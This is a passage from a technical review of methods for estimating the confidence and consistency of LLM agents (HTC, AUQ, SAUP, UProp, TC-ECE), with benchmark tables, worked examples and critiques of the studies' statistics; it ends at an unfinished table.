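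To turn the features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability, HTC uses logistic regression:

$$C = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the intercept $b$ come from runs with known outcomes. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting, which is a risk because each benchmark supplies at most 500 runs. One version keeps all the features, while the other, HTC-Reduced, uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

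### Results on eight benchmarks

The main results come from an agent that uses GPT-4.1 and writes Python code to call tools such as web search. HTC also improved on the raw scores of five other models on one benchmark, though all six models are now well behind the strongest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the final answers were right, and its judgments matched those of human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues checked. The table shows the results for HTC-Reduced.

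| Benchmark | What it tests | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
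| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Extremely hard expert questions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks with planning and several tools | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The paper's main comparison with simpler scores covers three of these benchmarks. Temperature scaling corrects every confidence by dividing its log-odds by the same constant.

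| Method | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Average token confidence in the last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

HTC ranks runs noticeably better than the alternatives on SimpleQA and GPQA. ECE falls by far the most on HLE, from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031 with HTC, but AUROC there rises only from 0.614 to 0.644.

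HTC may have learned little on HLE beyond the fact that the agent usually fails. The main results don't include the success rate $p$, but we can estimate it from the other figures. If a method gives nearly the same confidence to every answer, its Brier score is roughly the squared gap between that confidence and $p$, plus $p(1-p)$. The last-step score has a Brier score of 0.561 and a gap of 0.686, so $p(1-p)$ is roughly 0.561 − 0.686², or 0.09, which fits a success rate of about 10%. Forecasting 10% for every question would then give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, and HTC-Reduced's Brier score was 0.090.

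The gain in ranking is also within the noise. At that success rate, only about 50 of the 500 answers are right, so the AUROC has a standard error of around 0.04. Temperature scaling shouldn't change a ranking, yet the AUROC of the last-step score moved from 0.604 to 0.628, presumably because of how the researchers split the data.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to find the frequency of the last note of a German folk song. It answered incorrectly with a last-step confidence of 0.973, which HTC lowered to 0.052. That is only slightly better than 0.10, which was about the right forecast for any HLE question.

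Temperature scaling was also bound to do badly here. It can pull a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, so it can't reach 10%. HTC can reach 10% because it has an intercept. A fairer comparison would use a logistic model with an intercept and only one feature. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests such a baseline alongside HTC, using the average token probability over the run as the baseline's only feature and leaving out a final step that only submits the answer.

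### Whether changes across steps add anything

Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, all except GAIA, and fitted the calibrator to 15 combinations of the four groups.

| Features | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 0.843 | 0.033 |
| All except Dynamics | 0.842 | 0.040 |
| Position and Stability | 0.840 | 0.041 |
| Stability only | 0.828 | 0.036 |
| Position only | 0.823 | 0.037 |
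| Dynamics only | 0.794 | 0.034 |
| Structure only | 0.783 | 0.054 |

The paper's text attributes the best result for a single group, 0.828, to Dynamics, but its table lists that figure under Stability. By the table's figures, within-step volatility predicted success better than changes across steps did. Removing Dynamics lowered AUROC by 0.001, compared with a standard deviation of 0.013.

Macro-level stability may still be useful, because a linear model can reconstruct the change from first step to last without Dynamics, by taking the difference between two Position features. But there is little evidence here that the path between those two steps adds much.

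Pooling the benchmarks inflates all of these figures. The full set's 0.843 is higher than the best AUROC on any single benchmark, 0.816. The benchmarks have very different success rates, so a score based only on whether a question came from MATH500 or HLE would rank many pairs of runs correctly. The Structure features, which are only counts of steps and tokens, still reached 0.783.

The most useful features varied by benchmark. Those for GPQA came mostly from the first and last steps, while those for SimpleQA were a wider mix. The two features that ranked first most often, each in five of the 40 fitted models, were how far the most confident token in the last step stood above that step's average and how much the number of tokens varied between steps.

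### Using a calibrator on new tasks

Transfer tests give more direct evidence about what HTC learns. Zhang and colleagues trained HTC-Reduced on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. In each pair, the transferred calibrator comes first, followed by one trained on the target benchmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070, 0.082 | 0.732, 0.729 |
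| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304, 0.102 | 0.629, 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028, 0.055 | 0.689, 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504, 0.031 | 0.645, 0.644 |

The last row is the most informative. An HTC calibrator that had never seen HLE ranked HLE runs just as well as one trained on them, but its probabilities were about 50 points off. It could still separate good runs from bad ones, but the success rate it had learned in training didn't apply to HLE.

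Statisticians call a change in the success rate label shift, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that methods for correcting it exist. Suppose 80% of the training runs succeeded, and the calibrator gives a new run a success probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. On the new benchmark only 10% of runs succeed, so the prior odds fall from 4 to 1/9, a factor of 36. Dividing the run's odds by 36 gives 1/9, or a probability of 0.1. The correction assumes that successful runs look the same on both benchmarks, and that failed runs do too. It also requires an estimate of the new success rate, which usually means labelling some runs.

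Zhang and colleagues also trained a General Agent Calibrator on the seven pooled benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA directly, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686. They describe it as a promising "universal reliability layer". The calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task.

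HTC needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models such as Claude that don't supply them. It also scores a run only after the run has finished. The researchers suggest scoring partial runs to give an early warning but haven't tested this.

### Repeating only the last step

*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) uses a measure that falls between examining a single run and repeating the whole run. It keeps everything before the final answer fixed and samples five short answers from that point. It then records how many agree with the original answer, how concentrated the answers are, and the gap between the two most common ones.

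Suppose the agent has told a customer that she's insured. Four of the five new answers agree and one doesn't. The agreement is 0.8 and the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The concentration score is one minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum, $\log 5$, which gives 0.69.

All five answers are based on the same tool calls and outputs, so their variation is a fairly clean measure of interpretation uncertainty. For the same reason, it can't show whether a fresh run would have looked up a different booking. The method combines these agreement figures with hidden states and statistics about the run.

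### Repeating the whole run

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs in total. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all now several generations old. The tasks involved contacts, email, calendars and a product inventory. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation started with the model.

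Tool-sequence similarity (TSS) compares the order of tool names in each pair of runs. If $s_j$ is the sequence in run $j$, and there are $N$ runs, it is

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(s_j,s_k)}{\max(|s_j|,|s_k|)}\right)$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Argument consistency (AC) compares the calls at the same step number in each pair of runs. If $f_{j,i}$ is the set of parameter-value pairs in step $i$ of run $j$, it is

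$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(j,k,i)\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{|f_{j,i}\cap f_{k,i}|}{|f_{j,i}\cup f_{k,i}|}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains every pair of runs and every step that both runs reach. Suppose two runs create a calendar event with the same date and time but different titles. They share two parameter-value pairs out of four different ones, so the score is 0.5.

Average TSS was 0.87 and average AC was 0.69. Llama had the lowest TSS, at 0.71, and the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had a TSS of 0.79 and an AC of 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 for the other tasks.

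The agents succeeded in 77.1% of runs. Task-model combinations with a TSS of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those below 0.90. A figure caption gives almost the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds, so it is unclear which groups the percentages describe. The correlation with success was 0.32 for TSS and 0.12 for AC, and only the TSS correlation was statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the arguments is "benign".

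### Is variation in the arguments harmless?

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. AC doesn't isolate the arguments, because it normally falls to zero wherever two runs call different tools, as Yagubyan acknowledges. One of the tasks is to find an email from Acme Corp, look up Dave, and schedule a meeting. Suppose one run does all three, and another skips the email search but uses the same arguments for the other two calls. The sequences differ by one insertion in three, so TSS is 0.67. But AC matches calls by step number, so it compares the email search with the lookup and the lookup with the meeting, and the result is zero.

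A better measure would first match calls to the same tool and compare arguments only within those matches. It would also need to separate harmless differences from serious ones. Two calendar events score 0.5 on AC whether they differ in title or in date. If most differences are in titles and search phrases, the few wrong dates will hardly affect the correlation, however much damage they do.

The statistical evidence is weak too. The reported p-values imply about 75 data points, although six models and 19 tasks give 114 combinations. With 75 points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.11 to 0.34, which includes the 0.32 correlation for tool sequences. The study therefore doesn't rule out that argument variation matters just as much. The real interval is probably wider, because the six models all attempted the same tasks.

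The scoring rules also give more weight to the tool sequence than to the arguments. A run counts as correct only if it uses every required tool, so skipping one lowers both TSS and success by definition. The rules check some arguments, such as the date of a meeting, but not others. For a task about the value of the electronics in stock, the published criteria check only the product category and whether the output contains a number, so an agent that gave the calculator the wrong sum would apparently pass.

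Hard tasks may cause both varied tool sequences and failures, which would create a correlation between the two even if a developer could learn nothing about a particular task by checking for variation. Lenient scoring on vague tasks could weaken the correlation between varied arguments and failure. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, any call to the calendar tool counts, so very different arguments can all pass.

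*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of 8,000 runs, found that task difficulty confounded the link between consistency and success. Comparing several runs of the same task by the same model, to see whether the unusual ones fail more often, controls for difficulty. Yagubyan recommends flagging single runs that differ from a reference sequence, but the study reports results only for groups of ten runs.

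### Testing for consistency when the wording changes

A developer may also want to know whether an agent behaves the same way when the request changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes one statistical test for outputs and another for trajectories.

Output consistency is measured as the average similarity across all pairs of outputs, where 1 means identical or equivalent. The null hypothesis is that the true average is 1, or perfect consistency. Since no pair can score above 1, a single mismatch disproves it. A significant result therefore means only that the agent isn't perfectly consistent, which is true of nearly every agent. An estimate of how often its outputs disagree is more useful.

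The trajectory test asks a better question. It compares runs on the original task with runs on an altered version. If $k$ is the similarity of two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are original runs, and $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\tau'$ are altered ones, the test uses

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(\tau,\tau')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde\tau,\tilde\tau')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\tau,\tilde\tau)]$$

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when both sets of runs come from the same distribution. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.5 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the alteration changed the agent's behaviour. If all three averages are 0.4, the result is zero, and the agent passes even though it does something different nearly every time, because the new wording didn't make it any more erratic.

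Raj and colleagues tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2, on software repairs, data transformation and BFCL's function calls. One alteration made the agent fetch a bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. OpenHands then fixed only 25.3% of the bugs. Its mix of actions remained very similar (0.931), but their order was much less so (0.549). The researchers interpret this as a weakness in sequencing, though part of the change must come from the extra steps the task now required.

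The method records the names of the actions in each run but not their arguments. In one example, it counts two calls to a personality-test tool as identical even though only one includes `scale="medium"`. The problem is worse for Codex on the data tasks, where nearly every action is a shell command with the same name. Its mix of actions scored 0.96 to 0.98, but any two runs made up of shell commands would score close to 1, whatever the commands did. Its order score of about 0.65 may mostly reflect that one run was typically a third shorter than the other.

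The data tasks also show why checking only the start of a run can fail. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps and suggests monitoring only those. But even the hard office tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two steps make up most of the run. When Raj and colleagues shuffled the column headers in a database, OpenHands explored it the same way as before and diverged only when it began to write code that used the columns.

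### Why a stable agent can be consistently wrong

Low consistency limits how accurate an agent can be, but high consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the agent gives with probability $p$. Two runs agree with probability $s = \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the agent gives answer $i$. One term of that sum is $p^2$, so $p$ can't exceed $\sqrt{s}$. If two runs agree a quarter of the time, the agent is right at most half the time. If they always agree, $p$ can be 1 or 0. The upper limit doesn't hold for tool sequences, because several different sequences may be right.

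Some measures of consistency hide this problem. In their experiments, Raj and colleagues count two outputs as consistent if both pass or both fail. If runs are independent, an agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and so does an agent that fails 90% of the time, even if it gives a different wrong answer on every run. They describe both of their agents as consistently wrong on the altered data tasks, but pass/fail scores and action names can't show that the answers were the same.

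*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* has clearer evidence. It counts a question as hard if the models averaged under 40% on it. In 61 combinations of a hard question and a model, the agent followed at most two different action sequences, and automatic scoring marked it wrong in 52 of them (85%). About 70% of those 52 were apparently real errors, in which the agent committed to a wrong answer. Most of the 61 were likely to be wrong anyway because the questions were hard, but a developer who trusted the agent for repeating its actions would still have been misled most of the time.

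An agent can repeat the same error until its run ends. In one test, OpenHands with Kimi K2 only had to write down a function call for the area of a triangle, and it succeeded when the required format was JSON. When the format was XML, it called a text editor without the required argument `security_risk`, got an error message, and repeated the mistake about 18 times until the run timed out after five minutes. Raj and colleagues attribute the agent's near-total failure on the XML tasks to malformed XML, but the visible error in this run, the only failed one they reproduce, is the missing argument.

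A silent error, such as the one caused by the stale insurance record, can be just as steady.

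## Do calibrated steps add up to a calibrated run?

Suppose every step of a run succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the run succeeds only if every step does. The chance of success is then about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Calibration errors compound too. If the agent's confidence in each step is 99.5% instead of 99%, multiplying those confidences over 50 steps gives 78%, 17 points too high.

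Steps in a real run usually depend on each other, because the agent chooses each action based on everything before it. Multiplying the step confidences can then give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Two steps that depend on one coin

Lin and colleagues prove this with a fair coin. One agent's two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Another agent's first step succeeds only on heads and its second only on tails. Every step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for both agents, but the first agent's run succeeds half the time and the second agent's run never succeeds.

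The first agent is like one that guesses which of two bookings a customer means, looks up that booking and then cancels it. Both steps are right or both are wrong. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both rates are 0.9 and the correlation is 0.5, both steps succeed 85.5% of the time instead of 81%.

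For a longer run, let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step $k$, and let $q_k$ be its success rate when every earlier step has succeeded. The chance $R$ that all $T$ steps succeed is exactly the product of the $q_k$. Lin and colleagues show how far off the product of the $p_k$ can be:

$$\left|R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\right| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|$$

The first coin agent's second step succeeds half the time overall, but it always succeeds when the first step does. The bound is therefore 0.5, and the actual error is 0.25. The bound gets looser as runs get longer. In a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1, and is therefore useless, once the correlation between success at each step and success at all earlier steps reaches about 0.13.

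Lin and colleagues measured this dependence on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent had up to 50 steps to finish a task. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from the goal, according to the simulator's planner. For Qwen3.5 9B, the product of the step success rates after 20 steps was 0.490, but the share of runs with no wrong step by then was 0.622. The error was therefore 0.132, and the bound was 0.233. After 50 steps, the error was still only 0.135, but the bound had grown to 0.757.

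The bound covers success rates but not the agent's reported confidence, which can also be wrong. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions in chains of four, its ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. They found a positive correlation between errors in only one of four conditions. In that condition, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the calibration error and dependence for 0.048. A developer who multiplies stated confidences should probably fix the overconfidence first.

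All of this assumes that a run succeeds exactly when every step does, so no later step can repair a failure. An agent that looks up the wrong booking and then the right one breaks this assumption. On ALFWorld, about 60% of runs with a wrong step later got back to where they had been before the mistake, yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the mistake, though harder tasks could also cause both the mistakes and the failures. The assumption also fails in the other direction. By their figures, roughly a fifth of Qwen's runs without any wrong step still failed, presumably because a step that achieves nothing counts as right.

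One way to avoid the problem is to count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed after it, so that the steps determine the outcome by definition. But nobody can observe during the run whether a step meets this definition, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the run's chance of success.

### Multiplying scores within one call

The same error can occur inside a single tool call. Suppose an agent picks the right tool in 80% of its calls and gives it the right arguments in 90% of those. The whole call is then right 72% of the time. If the developer counts the arguments as wrong whenever the tool is wrong, the arguments are also right in 72% of all calls. Separate tool and argument scores, each calibrated on all calls, would then average 0.80 and 0.72. Multiplying those averages gives 0.58 instead of 0.72, because it counts the tool errors twice.

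To avoid this, the developer should calibrate the argument score only on calls that used the right tool. Its average is then 0.90, and 0.80 × 0.90 gives the correct 0.72. The earlier comparison of agents A and B used such conditional rates, so its 68.4% was correct. Similarly, the developer should calibrate the interpretation score only on cases where the tool and arguments were both right.

To score individual calls, the scores must be accurate in combination as well as on conditional average. For example, they must be accurate when confidence in the tool is high but confidence in the arguments is low.

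### Checking confidence while the run is still going

Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At chosen points in each run, the agent or another method estimates the probability that the run will eventually succeed. TC-ECE applies the ordinary ECE formula to these estimates, counting each checkpoint as one prediction and using the run's success or failure in place of a right or wrong answer. This needs only the final outcome of each run, not a label for every step.

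Pooling checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose 14 of the 20 runs that reach step 1 eventually succeed, as do 4 of the 10 that continue to step 2. An agent that always states 60% confidence is underconfident by 10 points at step 1 and overconfident by 20 at step 2. But 18 of the 30 pooled checkpoints belong to successful runs, which is exactly 60%, so TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, which is average confidence minus the success rate, at different stages of the run.

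The experiments tested Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld. Of the four models, only Gemini was recently a frontier model, and all the long runs come from the two smallest. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in that action and in the success of the run. The baseline was a logistic regression with the step number as its only input.

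| Model and test | Stated confidence in the run: TC-ECE, AUROC | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.084, 0.630 | 0.046, 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.193, 0.732 | 0.021, 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650, 0.293 | 0.093, 0.662 | 0.009, 0.768 |

Stated confidence didn't consistently beat the baseline. On ALFWorld, it was worse at both calibration and ranking. For Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, the differences were too small to be convincing after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's stated confidence ranked checkpoints better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's.

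The next table gives the signed gaps. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and test | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. Recalibrating Qwen2.5's estimates on the pooled checkpoints cut its TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. On ALFWorld, by contrast, confidence in single steps was too low throughout, so lowering all of an agent's confidence scores would have made the underconfidence worse.

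Even an agent that stated the same probability at every step would show this drift and look increasingly overconfident. Successful ALFWorld runs end when the task is done, while failing ones tend to continue to the 50-step limit, so the success rate among unfinished runs falls with every step. Adding the step number to the recalibration might fix much of this, but the comparison doesn't include a method that uses both.

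The baseline's good ranking on ALFWorld also has limited practical use. It gives every run at step 10 the same score, so it can't identify which of them will fail. Its AUROC comes entirely from comparing checkpoints at different steps. Such comparisons may also explain much of Llama's worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.293. The signed gaps imply that Llama's average confidence rose from about 0.6 early in the run to at least 0.83 late in the run, when most of the remaining runs were failing. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore Llama's confidence. That is true for a monitor that uses one threshold for the whole run, but these figures don't show whether confidence can rank runs at the same step.

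### The last, average or lowest confidence

Instead of asking for the probability that the whole run will succeed, a developer can combine the confidence scores for its steps. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three ways of doing this:

$$C_{\text{last}} = c_T, \qquad C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad C_{\min} = \min_t c_t$$

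A run with step confidences of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 has a final-step confidence of 0.9, an average of 0.82, a minimum of 0.6 and a product of 0.51.

The argument for using the minimum is that if every step has to succeed, the run can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. The minimum is exactly right for the first coin agent but too high when the steps are independent.

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 50 steps. ReAct is the standard agent design from earlier sections, and AUQ (agentic uncertainty quantification) is their method.

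| Agent and test | Last: ECE, AUROC | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ALFWorld | 0.306, 0.913 | 0.286, 0.783 | 0.255, 0.667 |
| AUQ, ALFWorld | 0.174, 0.968 | 0.162, 0.905 | 0.093, 0.791 |
| ReAct, WebShop | 0.335, 0.863 | 0.342, 0.758 | 0.329, 0.608 |
| AUQ, WebShop | 0.188, 0.888 | 0.215, 0.782 | 0.210, 0.755 |

The last confidence score ranked runs best and the minimum ranked them worst, and the same was true for the other five methods in the study. But the minimum was the best calibrated in three of the four rows. It is lower than the other two scores, which helps correct for an agent's overconfidence even when the low score comes from a harmless moment of doubt.

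The high AUROC for the last confidence is weak evidence that confidence can give early warning. By the last step, the agent has often either finished the task or got stuck, and its confidence may only reflect which of these happened. Lin and colleagues found much lower figures on ALFWorld across all steps, but they also used weaker models and asked a different question.

AUQ uses the confidence scores during the run as well. It keeps each stated confidence in the agent's memory, together with the agent's reason for doubt. If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent reconsiders the step three times. AUQ then scores each proposed action $a$ by

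$$S(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} c^{(k)}\,\mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = a]$$

and takes the action with the highest score. If two attempts choose to cancel with confidence 0.7 and 0.8, and one chooses to rebook with 0.95, cancelling scores 0.50 and rebooking 0.32, so the agent cancels.

AUQ raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop. Zhang and colleagues say that AUQ corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes, but those figures match the ALFWorld success rates only if both are percentages of all tasks. In that case, AUQ corrected about 39% of the failures and lost about 6% of the successes.

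On ALFWorld, keeping doubts in memory without the reconsideration step cut the ECE of the last confidence from 0.306 to 0.109, lower than the full method's, but raised the success rate only to 65.7%. Reconsidering a step may worsen calibration. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones.

### Giving some steps more weight

The simple average treats an uncertain detour the same as an uncertain cancellation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight based on the agent's situation. SAUP stands for situation awareness uncertainty propagation, and its score for a run of $N$ steps is

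$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

$U_i$ is the average negative log-probability of the reasoning and action tokens in step $i$. Squaring gives large values more influence. Two steps with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4 and equal weights of 1 produce a score of 0.32, and doubling the second weight raises it to 0.58.

The weights $W_i$ come from two distances. One measures how far the run has strayed from the question, and the other measures how poorly the tool's output matches the action. A separate language model trained on question answering computes both. In the simplest version, the weight is the sum of the two distances. The main version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of measurements. Its three states are a correct path, a moderate deviation and a large deviation, and training it requires runs labelled by hand.

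The table shows the AUROC for three question-answering sets. The first column is for the best score that uses only the final step, and the second is for a score that weights every step equally.

| Test and model | Final step only | Equal weights | SAUP, distances added | SAUP, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.755 |
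| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.809 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.806 | 0.809 |

Earlier steps contain some useful information, since weighting all steps equally beats using only the final step in eight of nine rows. Unequal weights improve the results further, but nearly all of the large gains are on StrategyQA. Adding the distances together works almost as well there as the trained model and requires no hand-labelled runs. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the distances predict errors without the token probabilities. On StrategyQA, where equal weights achieve very little, the distances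 may account for most of the method's ability to predict errors.

SAUP was also evaluated only by AUROC. Its score isn't a probability, so a developer would have to calibrate it before weighing it against the harm a wrong action would cause. All three models are now old.

### Inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide a step's uncertainty into a part of its own and a part it inherits. If $y_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $x$ is the task, then

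$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},x) + I(y_t;\,y_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

The earlier split of tool-selection uncertainty used the same identity, with the reasoning text in place of the earlier actions. The first term on the right is the step's own uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty it inherits from earlier actions. If an agent is equally likely to cancel or rebook, and then always sends the matching confirmation, the confirmation step has no uncertainty of its own but inherits one bit.

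Computing the inherited part exactly would require every possible path through the task. UProp instead samples ten runs, with ten candidate actions at each step, and continues each run from one of the candidates. It estimates what step $t$ inherits from the step before it as

$$-\log\sum_{n=1}^{N} K_N\bigl(d(y_{t-1}^{(n)},\,y_{t-1}^{(k)})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{t-1}^{(k)}$ is the action the agent took, $y_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is one of the $N$ candidates, and $d$ is the difference between their texts. The function $K_N$ decreases as $d$ grows. UProp adds a similar term for each earlier step.

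This estimate doesn't include the current action $y_t$, so it measures how much the earlier candidates varied, not whether the variation affected what the agent did next. Suppose an agent can look up two bookings in either order before asking the customer which one she means. The order doesn't affect the question, but UProp would still count variation in the order as inherited uncertainty. Duan and colleagues found that inherited uncertainty dominates in later steps, but this may be partly because later steps have more of these terms.

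To make runs of different lengths comparable, UProp divides the total by another sum. If $u_t$ is a step's own uncertainty and $e_t$ is what it inherits, the score for one sampled run is

$$\frac{\sum_t (u_t+e_t)}{\sum_t (1+e_t/u_t)} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,u_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = 1+\frac{e_t}{u_t}$$

The right-hand side shows that the score is a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties. Inherited uncertainty affects only the weights, and it gives the most weight to steps with little uncertainty of their own. In the cancel-or-rebook example, if the confirmation step had 0.01 bits of its own uncertainty instead of none, the score would be about 0.02 bits, even though cancelling and rebooking are equally likely.

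UProp still did slightly better than simpler scores in tests on five models from 2025 or earlier. On AgentBench-OS, a set of 144 Linux tasks, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for predictive entropy averaged over the steps. With so few tasks, the standard error for each model is around 0.04. On StrategyQA, UProp averaged 0.628 and predictive entropy 0.593. The gains of up to 11 points that Duan and colleagues report are over the weakest alternative.

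Their own test of the two parts probably exaggerates the value of the inherited one. Removing it lowered the average AUROC on AgentBench-OS from 0.771 to 0.718, but the remaining part is based on predictive entropy, which scored 0.748 when simply averaged over the steps. The full method scored only about two points higher than that, and it required 100 sampled actions for each step number.

### Whether these methods separate the parts of a call

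None of these methods separates uncertainty in tool selection, arguments and output interpretation. AUQ elicits one confidence score per step. SAUP combines the probabilities of the reasoning, the tool name and the arguments, and the tool's output affects only the step's weight. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from the previous section, also pools the tokens in each step.

UProp compares whole actions as text, so two flight searches with the origin and destination swapped score as nearly identical. It also assumes that the same actions always produce the same outputs, which leaves out random tool noise.

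As with the earlier token scores, a developer could compute SAUP's $U_i$ separately for the tool name and the arguments. Interpretation would be harder to separate, because a misreading often appears only in the agent's next action. If the agent misreads an insurance record and then cancels a ticket, all of these methods attribute the uncertainty to the cancellation step.

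## Which frameworks cover which part, and does separating the parts help?

The methods above measure different parts of an agent's behaviour and need different kinds of access to the model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares such methods by whether they need token probabilities, a model's internals, repeated generations or training data. The table below uses similar categories, and its last column gives the largest model or hardest task each method was tested on.

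| Method | Part it measures | Access it needs | Largest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
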